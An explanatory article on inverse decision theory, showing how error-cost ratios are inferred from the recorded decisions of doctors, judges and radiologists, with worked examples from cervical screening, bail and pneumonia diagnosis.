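# Inferring the implied costs of errors from the recorded decisions of doctors, judges and loan officers

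## How a recorded decision reveals the price of an error

Inverse decision theory is a method for inferring, from the choices people make under uncertainty, how much they mind one kind of mistake compared with another. Doctors decide whether to treat a patient, judges whether to detain a defendant before trial, and loan officers whether to refuse an applicant, all before they know the truth. Each can make a false positive, which means acting (treating, detaining or refusing) when the feared condition or outcome was absent, or a false negative, which means failing to act when it was present. Few of them write down how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative, but their decisions depend on that number, and hospitals, courts and banks record the decisions.

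Researchers try to recover the error-cost ratio, which is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive. A doctor with a ratio of nine regards a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. "Cost" covers anything the decision maker cares about, including pain, death, lost liberty, money and blame. An implied weight is a cost calculated from observed decisions as the one that would make those decisions the best available, given some assumption about what the decision maker believed.

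In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, the Berkeley computer scientists Laidlaw and Russell credit the idea to Kalatu Davies and to Richard Swartz and colleagues, who developed it in the mid-2000s for doctors choosing treatments after a few yes-or-no tests. Its first clinical use was in screening for cervical precancer. The idea is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain a whole sequence of actions. Laidlaw and Russell say that knowing the weights helps to predict what someone will do in a new setting, lets a hospital check whether its doctors' trade-offs match the guidelines, and makes it possible to look for a better decision rule that serves the same values.

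### The threshold rule

Put the two costs on a scale where they add up to one, so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. Only their relative size affects the decision, so the scaling loses nothing. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. If the doctor treats, the patient turns out to be healthy with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If the doctor does not treat, the patient turns out to be sick with probability p, and the expected cost is p(1 − c). Treating is at least as good as not treating when

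(1 − p)c ≤ p(1 − c).

Multiplying out gives c − pc ≤ p − pc, and cancelling pc leaves c ≤ p. The decision threshold, the probability above which the doctor acts, is therefore c, and the error-cost ratio is (1 − c)/c. A threshold of 10% gives a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A threshold of 50% gives a ratio of 1, so the two errors count equally.

Pauker and Kassirer set out the clinical version of the rule in the 1970s and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The extended version has two thresholds for the probability of disease, because a doctor can often order a test before deciding. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between, where the test is worth its risks. When no further test is available, a single treatment threshold remains. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic,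 Hozo and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient, H is the net harm of treating a healthy one, and B/H is the error-cost ratio.

The calculation so far assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is unrealistic because a drug can have side effects in the sick as well as the healthy. A full account has four costs, one for each combination of treated or untreated with sick or healthy. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the four always reduce to the single number c, as long as a correct decision costs less than an incorrect one, so records of decisions can reveal at most c and not the four separate costs. This number is the extra cost of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that extra cost and the extra cost of leaving a sick patient untreated. If treatment costs 3 units for whoever receives it and untreated disease costs 30,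 then treating a healthy patient costs an extra 3 and leaving a sick one untreated costs an extra 30 − 3 = 27, which is again nine times as much, and c is 3/(3 + 27), or 10%.

The 27 in that example also depends on the treatment working completely. If the doctor believes instead that it prevents only half the damage, a treated sick patient costs 15 + 3 = 18, and failing to treat adds only 12. The threshold rises to 3/15, or 20%, and the ratio falls to four, although the doctor's view of how bad the disease is has not changed. In the formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, the threshold falls as the treatment gets more effective and rises with the weight the patient puts on its harms. An implied weight therefore mixes values with beliefs about what the action achieves, even when beliefs about risk are not in question.

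The same algebra applies to a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) assigns the judge one cost for releasing a defendant who then misbehaves, another for detaining one who would have behaved, and a benefit for detaining one who would have misbehaved. The judge does best to detain whenever the probability of misconduct exceeds a cutoff, which rises with the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved.

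The formula does not include how common the disease is, so raw error rates are a bad guide to values. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a team at Facebook, illustrates this with a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy and considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary course of treatment. The doctor therefore treats every patient whose risk exceeds 20%. Among the paper's hypothetical patients, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have the cancer, and more of the men are in the low-risk groups. As a result, the doctor misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's. The doctor applies the same threshold and ratio to everyone, but someone comparing the two miss rates might conclude that the doctor cares less about men.

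### One set of choices, two readings

Suppose a doctor's records show that she treated every patient with a 12% or higher risk of disease and no patient with a risk of 8% or lower, and that no patient fell in between. Her threshold must lie between 8% and 12%. A threshold of 12% implies an error-cost ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and a threshold of 8% implies a ratio of 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. Every ratio between these two would have produced the same decisions, so the range cannot be narrowed further from these records.

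That calculation assumes the doctor knows the risks. If the doctor instead believes every risk is double its true value, the patient at 12% seems to be at 24%, and the patient at 8% seems to be at 16%. The records are the same, but the doctor's threshold for believed risk now lies between 16% and 24%, so the implied ratio lies between 0.76/0.24 and 0.84/0.16, or about 3.2 to 5.3. This range does not overlap with the earlier one. A researcher who wrongly assumed accurate beliefs would overestimate the doctor's aversion to missing a case by more than a factor of two.

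The size of the distortion depends on where the threshold lies:

| True risk at which the doctor starts to treat | Ratio if the doctor's beliefs are accurate | Ratio if the doctor believes every risk is double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the mistake reverses the conclusion. The doctor minds a missed case more than an unnecessary treatment if their beliefs are accurate, but much less if they believe the risk is twice what it is.

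Bakalar and colleagues raise the same problem for differences between groups. If their hypothetical doctor treats women once their risk reaches 25% and men once it reaches 16%, the implied ratios are three for women and about five for men. The doctor may have judged that a missed cancer is more dangerous in men, but could equally be in the habit of overestimating men's risk, and the decisions would be the same either way.

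### How many decisions, and which ones

Laidlaw and Russell supplied the first statistical analysis of the method. They found that people's decisions reveal more about their values when they are unsure of the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so that decision does not reveal how anyone weighs public health against freedom of movement. But people would disagree about quarantining a traveller with some symptoms and no test, depending on how they weigh the two. If every case has a probability of either 0 or 1, any threshold in between yields the same decisions, so no procedure can recover c, however many decisions are recorded.

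Cases close to the threshold are the useful ones. Laidlaw and Russell show that ln(2/δ)/(dε) observed decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with at most a δ chance of failure, where d measures how densely cases are packed around the threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, d is 1, and 185 decisions give 95% confidence that the estimate is within two percentage points. If cases near the threshold are ten times scarcer, the same precision requires 1,845 decisions. They also prove that no other procedure can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

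If a threshold of about 10% is known only to within two percentage points, it could be anywhere from 8% to 12%, and the implied ratio anywhere from 7.3 to 11.5. Getting within half a point narrows the ratio to between 8.5 and 9.5 and takes 738 decisions when risks are evenly spread. Around a threshold of 50%, two points either way leaves the ratio between 0.92 and 1.08. Small errors in the threshold produce large errors in the ratio when people act at very low risks, as they often do when the feared outcome is death. For example, a threshold of 1% implies a ratio of 99, while one of 2% implies 49.

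Real decision makers also fall short of the best possible rule, and here the theory is more generous than one might expect. Laidlaw and Russell's example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat for a heart attack who, under pressure, looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Judged against the full medical record, some of this doctor's decisions look senseless. A researcher who knows which measurements the doctor used can recalculate each patient's risk from those alone, and on that scale the decisions switch from "leave" to "treat" at c again. The number of decisions required is the same as for a perfect decision maker. (A technical condition applies: raising c must only ever turn treatments into non-treatments, never the reverse. Rules that use a fixed subset of the data satisfy it.)

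A researcher who does not know what the doctor looked at needs more data. The number of decisions required then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the margin can take four times as many records, and it also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. Sometimes no amount of data is enough. Suppose two measurements are always both high or both low, and one decision maker acts when the first is high while another acts when the second is high. Their records will be identical, but the risks can be such that the first decision maker has a threshold of 40% and the second a threshold of 60%. The first then minds a false negative one and a half times as much as a false positive, and the second only two thirds as much. To exclude such cases, Laidlaw and Russell need a further assumption, roughly that a small change in c cannot suddenly make two kinds of rule much easier to tell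 apart.

Their positive results require the decision maker to fall short of the best rule in a specific way, such as by ignoring the ECG. If the researcher knows only that the doctor comes within some margin of cost of the best rule, it may be impossible to determine c, however long the record. The theorems also assume that the researcher knows the true risk in every case, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rare in practice. Finally, they assume that the decision maker minimises expected cost, but psychologists and economists have documented many departures from this. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians' actual thresholds often look implausibly far from those the classic model prescribes, and they list such departures among the possible reasons.

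### What the record leaves out

A researcher with real data lacks most of what the theorems take as given, starting with the decision-maker's beliefs. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that, without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and information can justify any pattern of choices. If a judge detains one defendant and releases another who looks riskier on paper, the judge may attach different costs to mistakes about the two defendants, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the record.

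Rambachan's solution is to assume that some characteristics affect the risk but not the costs. For instance, a researcher might allow that a defendant's race affects how a judge weighs the errors, but assume that a history of missed court dates matters only as evidence of risk. If the judge then releases people who are demonstrably riskier than others of the same race whom the judge detains, no set of costs can explain these decisions. The judge has made a prediction mistake, a systematic error in predicting risk from the available information. The test detects mistakes in ranking people by risk, but the doctor who doubles every risk would pass it, because doubling leaves the order of the patients unchanged. The test therefore cannot by itself settle which of the two ranges in the worked example is right.

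Differences in skill, meaning how well someone separates cases that have the condition from cases that do not, can also be mistaken for differences in preference. Suppose two doctors share a treatment threshold of 10%, and 20% of each doctor's patients are sick. The first cannot tell the patients apart, so rates everyone's risk at 20% and treats them all. The second identifies every patient correctly and treats only the 20% who are sick. Their treatment rates differ even though they weigh errors the same way, so treatment rates alone do not measure caution. Separating skill from preference is the central problem in the research on radiologists who diagnose pneumonia.

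Decision makers may also have private information, meaning facts they saw that never reached the record. Suppose a patient's recorded risk of a heart attack is 5%, but the doctor sees that the patient is grey and sweating, puts the risk at 15% and treats, in keeping with a threshold of 10%. A researcher who has only the file sees treatment at 5% and infers that the doctor considers a missed heart attack at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true ratio is nine. Private information also blurs the boundary between treated and untreated patients, because the doctor treats some patients and not others at the same recorded risk. From the file alone, this looks like noise, which is variation in decisions on like cases that no stable difference in values, beliefs or skill explains.

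Outcomes are often missing too, because the decisions themselves determine which ones can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that defendant. A bank likewise never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To estimate the risk at which a judge starts to detain, a researcher needs to know how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed.

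Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, but only if judges don't use private information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the combination of missing outcomes and private information as a separate problem. If a judge detained the defendants who seemed threatening in person, the released ones with matching files were the safer members of the group, and the assumption understates the risk of the rest. The researcher then underestimates the risk at which the judge detains, and so overstates how much the judge minds a false negative. The paper's remedy is either to report a range of possible answers or to assume that, among people with the same file, release is unrelated to the outcome. The same difficulty arises when people try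 to improve human decisions with software. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

### What comparable caseloads add

Some of this can be worked out when chance, or something close to it, decides who handles which case. Researchers call assignment quasi-random when the way cases reach decision makers, such as a rota, is unrelated to the cases' features. Caseloads are then comparable, so a difference in how often two people act must come from the people. Chyn and colleagues cite an early example from New Jersey, where criminologists reported in 1932 that the most severe judge had imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that courtroom, and the most lenient 33.6%.

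Comparable caseloads also help with missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants from the same pool. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss court. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. From the strict judge's record alone, anywhere from none to all of the 400 detained defendants might have missed court. The lenient judge's record lacks only 100 outcomes, so that caseload must contain between 180 and 280 people who would miss court if released. Leaving chance variation aside, the strict judge's caseload contains the same number, and 60 of them were released. So between 120 and 220 of the 400 detained defendants, or 30% to 55%, would have missed court.

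The comparison also puts bounds on the judges' thresholds. The lenient judge released 300 more people and saw 120 more missed court dates, a rate of 40% among the additional releases. If both judges rank defendants by risk in the same, correct order, those 300 people were too risky for the strict judge but acceptable to the lenient one, so their average risk must lie between the two thresholds. The strict judge's threshold is therefore at most 40%, and the lenient judge's is at least 40%. If both also judge the risks accurately, the strict judge's error-cost ratio is at least 1.5 and the lenient judge's is at most 1.5.

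Researchers can partly check whether assignment was as good as random by testing whether the recorded features of cases differ between decision makers. *Leniency Designs*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, provides procedures for assessing this and related assumptions. Chyn and colleagues describe how assignment can fail to be random. Some judges specialise in certain kinds of case, and others sit only at particular hours or on particular days, when the police may bring in a different mix of people. If a court sends felonies to one group of judges and misdemeanours to another, researchers can fairly compare judges only within the same group.

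Assignment does not correct mistaken beliefs, however. If both judges in the example overestimate every risk, their caseloads are still comparable, but both implied ratios come out too high. The calculation also assumed that both judges rank defendants in the same order, so that the lenient one releases everyone the strict one would, plus others. Judges who differ in skill, or in what they learn at a hearing, will not rank them the same way. Each would then release some defendants the other would detain, so the lenient judge's 300 additional releases would partly be the net result of these disagreements, and the 40% would no longer be certain to lie between the two thresholds.

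## Screening for cervical precancer

Cervical intraepithelial neoplasia is a patch of abnormal cells on the cervix that can turn into cancer. Mild cases often clear up without treatment. In the early 2000s the standard of care used up to three tests in sequence. A woman first had a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells taken from the cervix. If it was positive, she had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument, and if that was positive, a biopsy. Doctors treated her only if all three were positive. A false positive here means treating a woman who has no lesion, and the treatment can cause bleeding and make later births more likely to be premature. A false negative means leaving a lesion untreated.

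Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, treated this sequence as the observed decision. They assumed it was the best procedure available and asked what the costs would have to be for that to be true. Two years later, the same team explained that they took this approach because researchers can usually estimate how common a disease is and how accurate the tests are, but struggle to quantify losses that combine patients' health with money.

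### Working back from the standard of care

Swartz and colleagues took the accuracy of the tests from published studies and a sample of 624 women. The unknowns were the cost of each test and the loss from each treatment decision, counting both money and the effects on the patient. They worked backwards through the sequence, because the value of a biopsy depends on what the doctor will do with the result, and the value of a colposcopy depends on whether a biopsy will follow. At each stage, the expected cost of the standard of care must be no higher than that of any alternative. An expected cost is the sum of the unknown costs, each multiplied by its probability, so each comparison gives a linear inequality, and the costs that satisfy all of them form a region.

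As an invented example, suppose 1,000 women have positive smears and 200 of them have a lesion. Colposcopy is positive for 130 of those 200 and for 320 of the 800 women without a lesion. Suppose also that the biopsy is always right.

| Strategy after a positive smear | Biopsies | Lesions left untreated | Healthy women treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: biopsy only if colposcopy is positive | 450 | 70 | 0 |
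| Treat at once if colposcopy is positive | 0 | 70 | 320 |
| Colposcopy and biopsy for everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No follow-up | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Let a biopsy cost 1 unit and a colposcopy 0.2. Let N be the extra cost of treating a healthy woman and M the extra cost of leaving a lesion untreated. The standard is at least as good as immediate treatment only if 450 biopsies cost no more than 320 unnecessary treatments, so N must be at least 1.4. It is at least as good as a biopsy for everyone only if the 70 missed lesions cost no more than the 550 biopsies saved, so M must be at most 7.9. It is at least as good as no follow-up only if finding 130 lesions is worth at least the cost of 450 biopsies and 1,000 colposcopies, so M must be at least 5.

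The region therefore contains every pair with M between 5 and 7.9 and N of at least 1.4. The error-cost ratio, M/N, is at most 5.6. It has no positive lower limit, because the standard never treats a healthy woman in this example and so would remain the best choice however bad unnecessary treatment was.

Swartz and colleagues used linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity under linear constraints, to calculate the limits of the real ratio. They reported a cost-benefit ratio, the inverse of the error-cost ratio, of at least 0.0862. If the standard of care is the best procedure, a missed lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This implies a risk threshold for treatment of at least 7.9% when no further test is available. Someone who considered a missed lesion 20 times as bad should prefer a different procedure.

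They concluded that the cost-benefit ratio was higher than previously reported and that the standard of care had a high benefit relative to its cost. The second conclusion doesn't follow from this bound, because the bound is only a minimum for the ratio of cost to benefit, and the cost could be much higher.

Their other bound is easier to apply to a patient. Treating straight after a positive colposcopy is better than the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the added cost of the biopsy. (If biopsies are always right, this implies that about 71% of the women who reach the biopsy are healthy, as in the invented example.) A woman who would find the biopsy and the wait for its result nearly as bad as the treatment might do better to skip the biopsy. A woman who hopes to have children and worries about a premature birth would probably want the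 biopsy first.

The method gives a region because it is based on only one choice from a short list of strategies. Larger samples of patients improve the estimates of test accuracy and so locate the region's edges more precisely. They don't shrink it to a point, because however many women go through the same three tests, there is still only one decision about the sequence. Laidlaw and Russell could narrow down a threshold by adding decisions because each of their cases had its own level of risk.

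### Two papers, opposite verdicts

The edges of the region are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how accurate colposcopy is. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) handles this with Bayesian methods, which give each unknown probability a distribution of plausible values instead of a single estimate. Each set of plausible values produces its own region, so one can calculate the probability that a given set of costs lies inside the region.

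The uncertainty can change the conclusion. If colposcopy in the invented example finds 100 of the 200 lesions instead of 130, M must be at least 6.2 for follow-up to be worthwhile, but at most 5.8 for the standard of care to be at least as good as a biopsy for everyone. No M satisfies both conditions, so no set of values would justify the standard of care.

In 2006 the team considered one alternative procedure that others had proposed, and found evidence in favour of the standard. A year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, the same five researchers (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) found that the standard was probably not optimal and that it would be better to require a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive smear.

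The most likely explanation is the choice of alternatives. A procedure can beat one alternative and lose to another, so adding an alternative to the comparison can shrink the region but cannot enlarge it. Without the "biopsy for everyone" row in the table above, the standard would look right for any M of 5 or more.

The data for the 2007 paper were also well suited to finding faults in the standard of care. They came from a research programme on optical detection, which enrolled women attending for a smear and women referred for colposcopy after a positive smear. Every woman had a smear result, a colposcopy result and a biopsy that at least two readers had examined. Ordinary clinical records have a selective labels problem because a woman with a negative colposcopy has no biopsy. The researchers avoided this problem by doing biopsies that the standard of care would have omitted. They also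 separated low-grade from high-grade disease, which matters because missing a mild lesion that would have cleared up does little harm.

Other evidence makes their preferred rule plausible. Sweet, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Cervical Cancer Screening*, cite trial data in which colposcopy identified only 64–67% of lesions, so a rule that withholds the biopsy after a negative colposcopy will miss many. But doctors also use the colposcope to decide where to take the sample. If nothing looks abnormal, they have to guess, and the biopsy may miss the lesion too. An analysis that defines disease by the biopsy result cannot include those misses, so it may overstate the benefit of the extra biopsies.

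Davies and colleagues coded each test as positive or negative, which may have introduced another distortion. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that when a test gives graded results, models with a fixed sensitivity and specificity lead to too little testing. The costs inferred from such a model would also be inaccurate.

The change of verdict affects the earlier numbers, because the ceiling of 11.6 depends on the standard being optimal, which the 2007 paper found improbable. Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. If a procedure is optimal, it provides information about the losses. If it isn't, analysts can work out which losses would have made it optimal and ask whether any of them are reasonable. Unless the region of such losses is empty, nobody can call the standard a mistake without a prior idea of which losses are reasonable, and the researchers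 had found that hard to specify.

A researcher can still make part of the inference by assuming that the profession chose the best procedure from a limited list, which Laidlaw and Russell's later version of the theory allows. If nobody had seriously considered a biopsy after every positive smear, the researcher could still infer from the standard how people weighed the options they did consider, but would need to know what those options were.

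### Thresholds read from individual doctors

Two decades earlier, John Eisenberg and John Hershey had tried to infer thresholds from the choices of individual doctors. They gave each doctor a written case and asked whether to test, treat or do neither, then added information and asked again. The doctors also estimated the probability of disease. A doctor who does nothing at an estimated probability of 5% but orders a test at 15% has a testing threshold between the two. Eisenberg and Hershey called the results "derived thresholds".

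Here too, each person's threshold is estimated as a range. The original method summarised a group by the band of probabilities that contained the most individual thresholds, but it could not test whether two groups differed. In *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions*, Young, Eisenberg and colleagues (1986) proposed averaging the midpoints of the ranges instead, with or without weights, so that standard statistical tests would apply.

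*Variation in Physicians' Decision-Making Thresholds in Management of a Sexually Transmitted Disease* (Winkenwerder, Levy and colleagues, 1993) used derived thresholds to compare 126 internists in Philadelphia with 31 experts. The experts would order a blood test for syphilis at a probability of 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700, and the internists at 0.034%, or about 1 in 2,900. The groups' thresholds for treating neurosyphilis did not differ significantly. Individual characteristics, such as years in practice, accounted for the gap in blood testing better than group membership did. The gap is weak evidence of how the groups weigh the two errors, because few people can tell 0.013% from 0.034% by intuition, and a testing threshold also depends on the price and accuracy of the test.

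Unlike the cervical studies, derived thresholds use the doctor's own stated estimate of the risk. This is a clear advantage, because a doctor who overestimates every risk will not necessarily look unusually afraid of missing a case. But the estimates may be poor. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, cite research showing that doctors judge probabilities inaccurately, and object that thresholds based on different people's intuitive estimates are hard to compare.

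Boland and Lehmann therefore left the estimates out. They showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment. They used a published calculator to find each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma, but did not show it to the doctors. Each doctor's threshold was the calculated risk at which the doctor was equally likely to recommend treatment or not. Among the 56 doctors analysed, the average threshold was 23%, an error-cost ratio of about 3.3, but the most common values were between 10% and 20%, which imply ratios between 9 and 4. Three doctors who never recommended treatment raised the average, because Boland and Lehmann assigned them a threshold halfway between the highest simulated risk and 100%. This approach makes doctors comparable, but their thresholds can again reflect mistaken beliefs about risk.

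Research on tuberculosis shows how much the result can depend on the method. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28 health workers in Rwanda put their treatment threshold at 52.5% when asked directly. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of harms and benefits was 2.8%, or 11.9% when the calculation included cost and regret. The corresponding error-cost ratios are 0.9, 35 and 7.4.

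### Whose values a standard of care reflects

Inferring values from a standard of care requires assuming, as de Rooij and colleagues explicitly do, that programme managers and physicians intuitively weigh the outcomes when they write guidelines and treat patients. The assumption has some merit, because many doctors have seen the results of a long-established procedure, and some would probably have pushed for a change if it produced far too many unnecessary treatments or missed cancers.

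Still, medical practices also persist for reasons other than how doctors weigh the two errors. The Hospitalist's *2023 Update on cervical disease* lists payment, laboratory set-up and clinical workflow among the obstacles to replacing the smear with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer. An inverse analysis of American practice would treat the continued use of smears as evidence of how bad doctors consider missed lesions relative to needless procedures, even though billing is part of the explanation. Habit matters too. Two of the specialists Boland and Lehmann recruited treated everyone whose eye pressure exceeded a fixed level, whatever the overall risk, so the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis.

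Doctors may not share a single practice that can be analysed. *Rate of detecting CIN3+ among patients with ASC-US using digital colposcopy* describes community clinics that are slow to adopt guidelines, and colposcopists who range from sampling only the most suspicious spot to taking biopsies from all four quadrants of the cervix. These doctors may nominally follow the same sequence of tests but accept quite different chances of missing a lesion.

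When doctors follow a guideline closely, their records show even less about how they weigh the errors themselves. The economist Manski notes that guidance to clinicians is increasingly set out in formal guidelines. A doctor who complies may agree with the guideline's trade-off, or may want to avoid a dispute with the hospital. The decision may not reflect the patient's own view of a biopsy or an early birth.

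The 2019 American consensus guidelines by Perkins, Guido and colleagues publish their thresholds and tie management to a patient's estimated risk, using current and past results. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *2019 ASCCP guidelines pearls for practitioners*, a woman whose risk of severe precancer is 60% or higher can have treatment without a biopsy first. The alternative to immediate treatment is a biopsy rather than no care, so the simple threshold formula misstates the costs of errors here. It turns 60% into an error-cost ratio of 0.67, as if an unnecessary treatment were worse than a missed precancer.

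A better reading compares treatment with biopsy. Of 100 women at 60% risk, 40 do not have severe precancer. If the two options are equally good at that risk, 40 unnecessary treatments are as bad as 100 biopsies, so each unnecessary treatment is as bad as 2.5 biopsies. That is consistent with the minimum of 1.4 from 2004, although the two analyses define disease differently. The harm of a biopsy here also has to include the extra visit, the lesions that colposcopy misses and the women who never come back. So even with a published threshold, the implied weight depends on what the committee believed would happen to a woman who was not treated that day.

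## Radiologists diagnosing pneumonia

A doctor who diagnoses a disease unusually often may be especially afraid of missing it, or may be bad at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The studies of cervical screening and of individual doctors' thresholds did not test which explanation applied. According to the Stanford policy research institute SIEPR, the standard view among health economists is that doctors treat similar patients differently because their preferences or practice styles differ. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019; final version 2022) tested that view in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using millions of chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration.

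Earlier economists had usually let doctors differ in either skill or preferences, but not both. Abaluck and colleagues assumed that doctors rank patients equally well and differ only in their thresholds, while Currie and MacLeod assumed that doctors have the same preferences and differ in skill. Chan and colleagues let both skill and preferences vary.

A positive here is a diagnosis of pneumonia. In 92.6% of cases the patient also received a prescription for a suitable antibiotic within five days.

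### Which radiologist reads which X-ray

The main analysis covers 4.66 million X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015 in 104 local units of the Veterans Health Administration, called stations. An emergency physician orders the X-ray, and it usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Assignment should therefore be quasi-random among patients who arrive at the same station at similar times, so the researchers adjusted for hour, day of the week and month at each station.

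They checked this with 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders, including age, blood pressure and previous illnesses. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but only weakly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. Some imbalance remained between radiologists' patients. A few stations have radiologists who read chest X-rays only when the regular ones are unavailable, and others have several sites that may attract different patients. The researchers therefore repeated the main analyses in the 44 stations where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists.

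As in the bail example, outcomes are available for only one of the two decisions. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, so researchers cannot count false positives directly. But an undiagnosed patient with pneumonia will often get worse and come back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient received a pneumonia diagnosis at a veterans' facility between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray.

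They then corrected for the many patients who had an X-ray for some other reason, such as a broken rib. A machine-learning model estimated that 33.6% of all patients had less than a 1% chance of a pneumonia diagnosis, and the researchers treated that share of cases as not at risk. They also corrected for pneumonia that no radiologist could have seen at the first visit, estimating that 2.6% of the at-risk patients without visible pneumonia developed it and returned.

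After these corrections, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnosed 8.9% of at-risk patients, and one at the 90th diagnosed 12.3%. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.8% between the same percentiles. Before the corrections, diagnosis rates ranged from 5.9% to 8.2% and miss rates from 1.7% to 2.7%. The ninefold difference in corrected miss rates therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for pneumonia that developed later.

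### More diagnoses and more misses

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia, and both rank the patients in the same order of risk. The first diagnoses the 90 riskiest and misses 10 cases. The second has a lower threshold and diagnoses the 120 riskiest, which includes the same 90 plus 30 more. Each extra diagnosis either catches a case the first radiologist missed or is a false positive, so the second radiologist can miss at most 10 cases. If the second radiologist misses 15, at least five of them must be cases the first would have caught, which a difference in thresholds cannot explain.

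If radiologists differ only in their thresholds, each additional diagnosis must change the number of misses by between −1 and 0. Chan and colleagues found a change of +0.29, meaning that radiologists who diagnosed 100 more patients also missed about 29 more. In the 44 better-balanced stations, the figure was +0.34. The researchers divided the patient characteristics into ten groups and tried all 1,024 combinations of them as controls, and no estimate came close to zero. A statistical method that treats each radiologist as a separate category gives a much smaller but still positive figure of +0.08.

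Sicker patients could produce the same pattern if they tended to go to radiologists who diagnose often. In the full sample, those radiologists' patients did have slightly riskier recorded characteristics, enough to predict about 0.10 extra misses for each additional diagnosis. In the 44 stations, the prediction was only 0.02, yet the actual slope was steeper. Unrecorded differences between patients could still contribute, but they would have to be large and unrelated to almost everything the hospital recorded.

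Economists use the term monotonicity for the assumption that the second radiologist diagnoses everyone the first would, plus others. Many studies rely on it when they compare strict and lenient decision makers to estimate how a decision affects people. Using that approach on these X-rays would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

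The radiologists' data passed the usual check, which tests whether people who act more often overall also do so within each subgroup. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often did so among older and younger patients, among white and non-white patients, and by day and by night. The violation appeared only when the researchers looked at which patients turned out to have the disease. A court's data could likewise pass the subgroup check and still violate the assumption behind the bounds on the two judges' thresholds in the first section.

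### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what a decision maker with a given level of skill can achieve. The vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of sick patients who get a diagnosis. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients who get one. A radiologist who diagnoses nobody is at the bottom left, where both rates are zero, and one who diagnoses everybody is at the top right, where both are 100%. As a radiologist becomes more willing to diagnose, both rates rise, tracing a curve between the two corners. For someone who guesses, the curve is a straight diagonal line. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve because they correctly diagnose more sick patients at the same false positive rate.

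Radiologists therefore fall on a curve set by their skill, at a point that depends on how they weigh the two errors. If they differed only in how they weighed the errors, their results would all lie along one rising curve. But the results in Chan and colleagues' study are widely scattered, and many radiologists do worse than a colleague on both rates.

Some radiologists can be ranked by skill with few further assumptions. If two radiologists see similar patients, and one both diagnoses pneumonia more often and misses more cases, that one is less skilled. A radiologist who diagnoses fewer patients than the other is also less skilled if the increase in missed cases is larger than the drop in diagnoses. Other pairs cannot be ranked, because a difference in thresholds could explain their results.

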